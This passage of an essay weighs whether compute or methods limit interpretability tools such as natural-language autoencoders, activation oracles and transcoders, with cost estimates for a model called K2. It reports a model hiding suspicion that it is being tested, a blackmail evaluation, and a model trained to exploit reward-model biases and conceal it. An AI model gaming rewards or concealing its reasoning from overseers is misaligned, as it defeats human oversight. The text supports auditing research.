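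The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a text takes about 500 times as much compute as running the model on it. The estimates below assume that K2 generates text at a tenth of its prefill speed.

| What the NLA reads on K2 | Activations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens from one transcript | 50 | 0.04 | $0.11 |
| Every token of a 10,000-token transcript | 10,000 | 8 | $22 |
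| Every token of a billion-token training run | 1 billion | 790,000 | $2.2 million |

Encoding the same billion tokens with a million-latent dictionary would take about 10 GPU-hours, or $27. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to apply NLAs to every token of a production training run, and impractical to use them on whole transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Activation oracles take much less compute per activation. An oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question, such as whether the model being studied thinks it is being tested, and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, so one question can cover a long passage. Asking about 1,000 activations and getting a 50-token answer takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on the passage again. *When Activation Oracles Learn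 Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles as LoRA fine-tunes of the model they study, so one copy of K2's weights could serve as both the oracle's base and the model being studied.

The drawback is that someone has to think of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have asked whether Opus 4.6 took its user for a Russian speaker. They also found that rewording a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10 percent, and that a question gives the oracle a cue for making up a plausible answer.

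### The case that compute is the limit

Some researchers think that more compute would give a much fuller picture of a model. Templeton and colleagues judge that finding every feature would take more compute than training the model, which implies that existing dictionaries are incomplete mainly because they are small. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, similarly call the massive compute needed to cover every layer a weakness of sparse dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reproduced the original model's next token more often.

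More money might close one gap in the NLA results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 privately suspected that it was being evaluated. They read only 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned this suspicion. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. But on a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the NLA descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own written text, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

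On K2, sampling 50 tokens from each of a thousand 5,000-token transcripts would cost about $110, and reading every token would cost $11,000. A developer could easily pay that for an important test. Reading every token might still not reveal the suspicion, since the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention it either.

### The case that methods and readers are the limit

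The strongest evidence on this side comes from an auditing test by the same team. The test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on fictional research about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. This version then learned to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behavior.

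With an NLA, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for single biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its training text included the fictional research, which would have taken almost no compute to process.

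A far larger dictionary might still have found the missing concept, but a team with access to a developer's computers got more from changing the method. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA two-thirds of the way through the model never produced a mention of reward models, but one just before the midpoint did.

More training doesn't seem to fix the NLA's worst fault either, which is that its descriptions contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised variance explained by roughly the same amount, but the rate of false claims that the researchers could check stayed about the same. The CLTs have a similar problem, since larger ones matched the original model's response to interventions slightly less well.

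The budget also has to cover people to read the output. At two hours per attribution graph and $100 an hour, reading about 6,300 graphs would cost as much as the K2 CLT. If only a quarter of those graphs give a satisfying explanation, the team would have explanations for about 1,600 prompts. A team studying a few hundred prompts will spend much more on the CLT than on readers, but readers become the larger expense if it wants to cover the model's behaviour broadly.

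Herbst and colleagues try to reduce both costs by labelling larger units, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, instead of latents. This requires no dictionary. K2 has 23,100 experts, and writing and checking a label for each would cost about $60 at the rates used earlier, compared with $79,000 for 30 million latents. A person who spent a minute on each expert could look at all of them in about ten weeks.

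They tested 12 models on 58 concepts and found that single neurons inside experts tracked concepts more cleanly than neurons in dense models, especially when the router selected a smaller share of experts. K2 selects one expert in 48, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the sparser models they tested, selects about one in 16. But for each concept they used the best expert in the whole model, which favours models with thousands of experts. A label such as "closes brackets in LaTeX" also gives little detail about an expert's 44 million weights, and an auditor may care about the experts whose jobs are harder to name.

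For K2, the two views are right about different parts of the table. For a single layer, a few thousand dollars already buys more latents than anyone will read, so better methods and more readers would help most. Compute and memory do limit tracing computations through all 61 layers and describing every token of a long transcript. Better methods may not ease those limits, because the NLA did better than the sparse autoencoder in the auditing test but needs thousands of times as much compute per activation.
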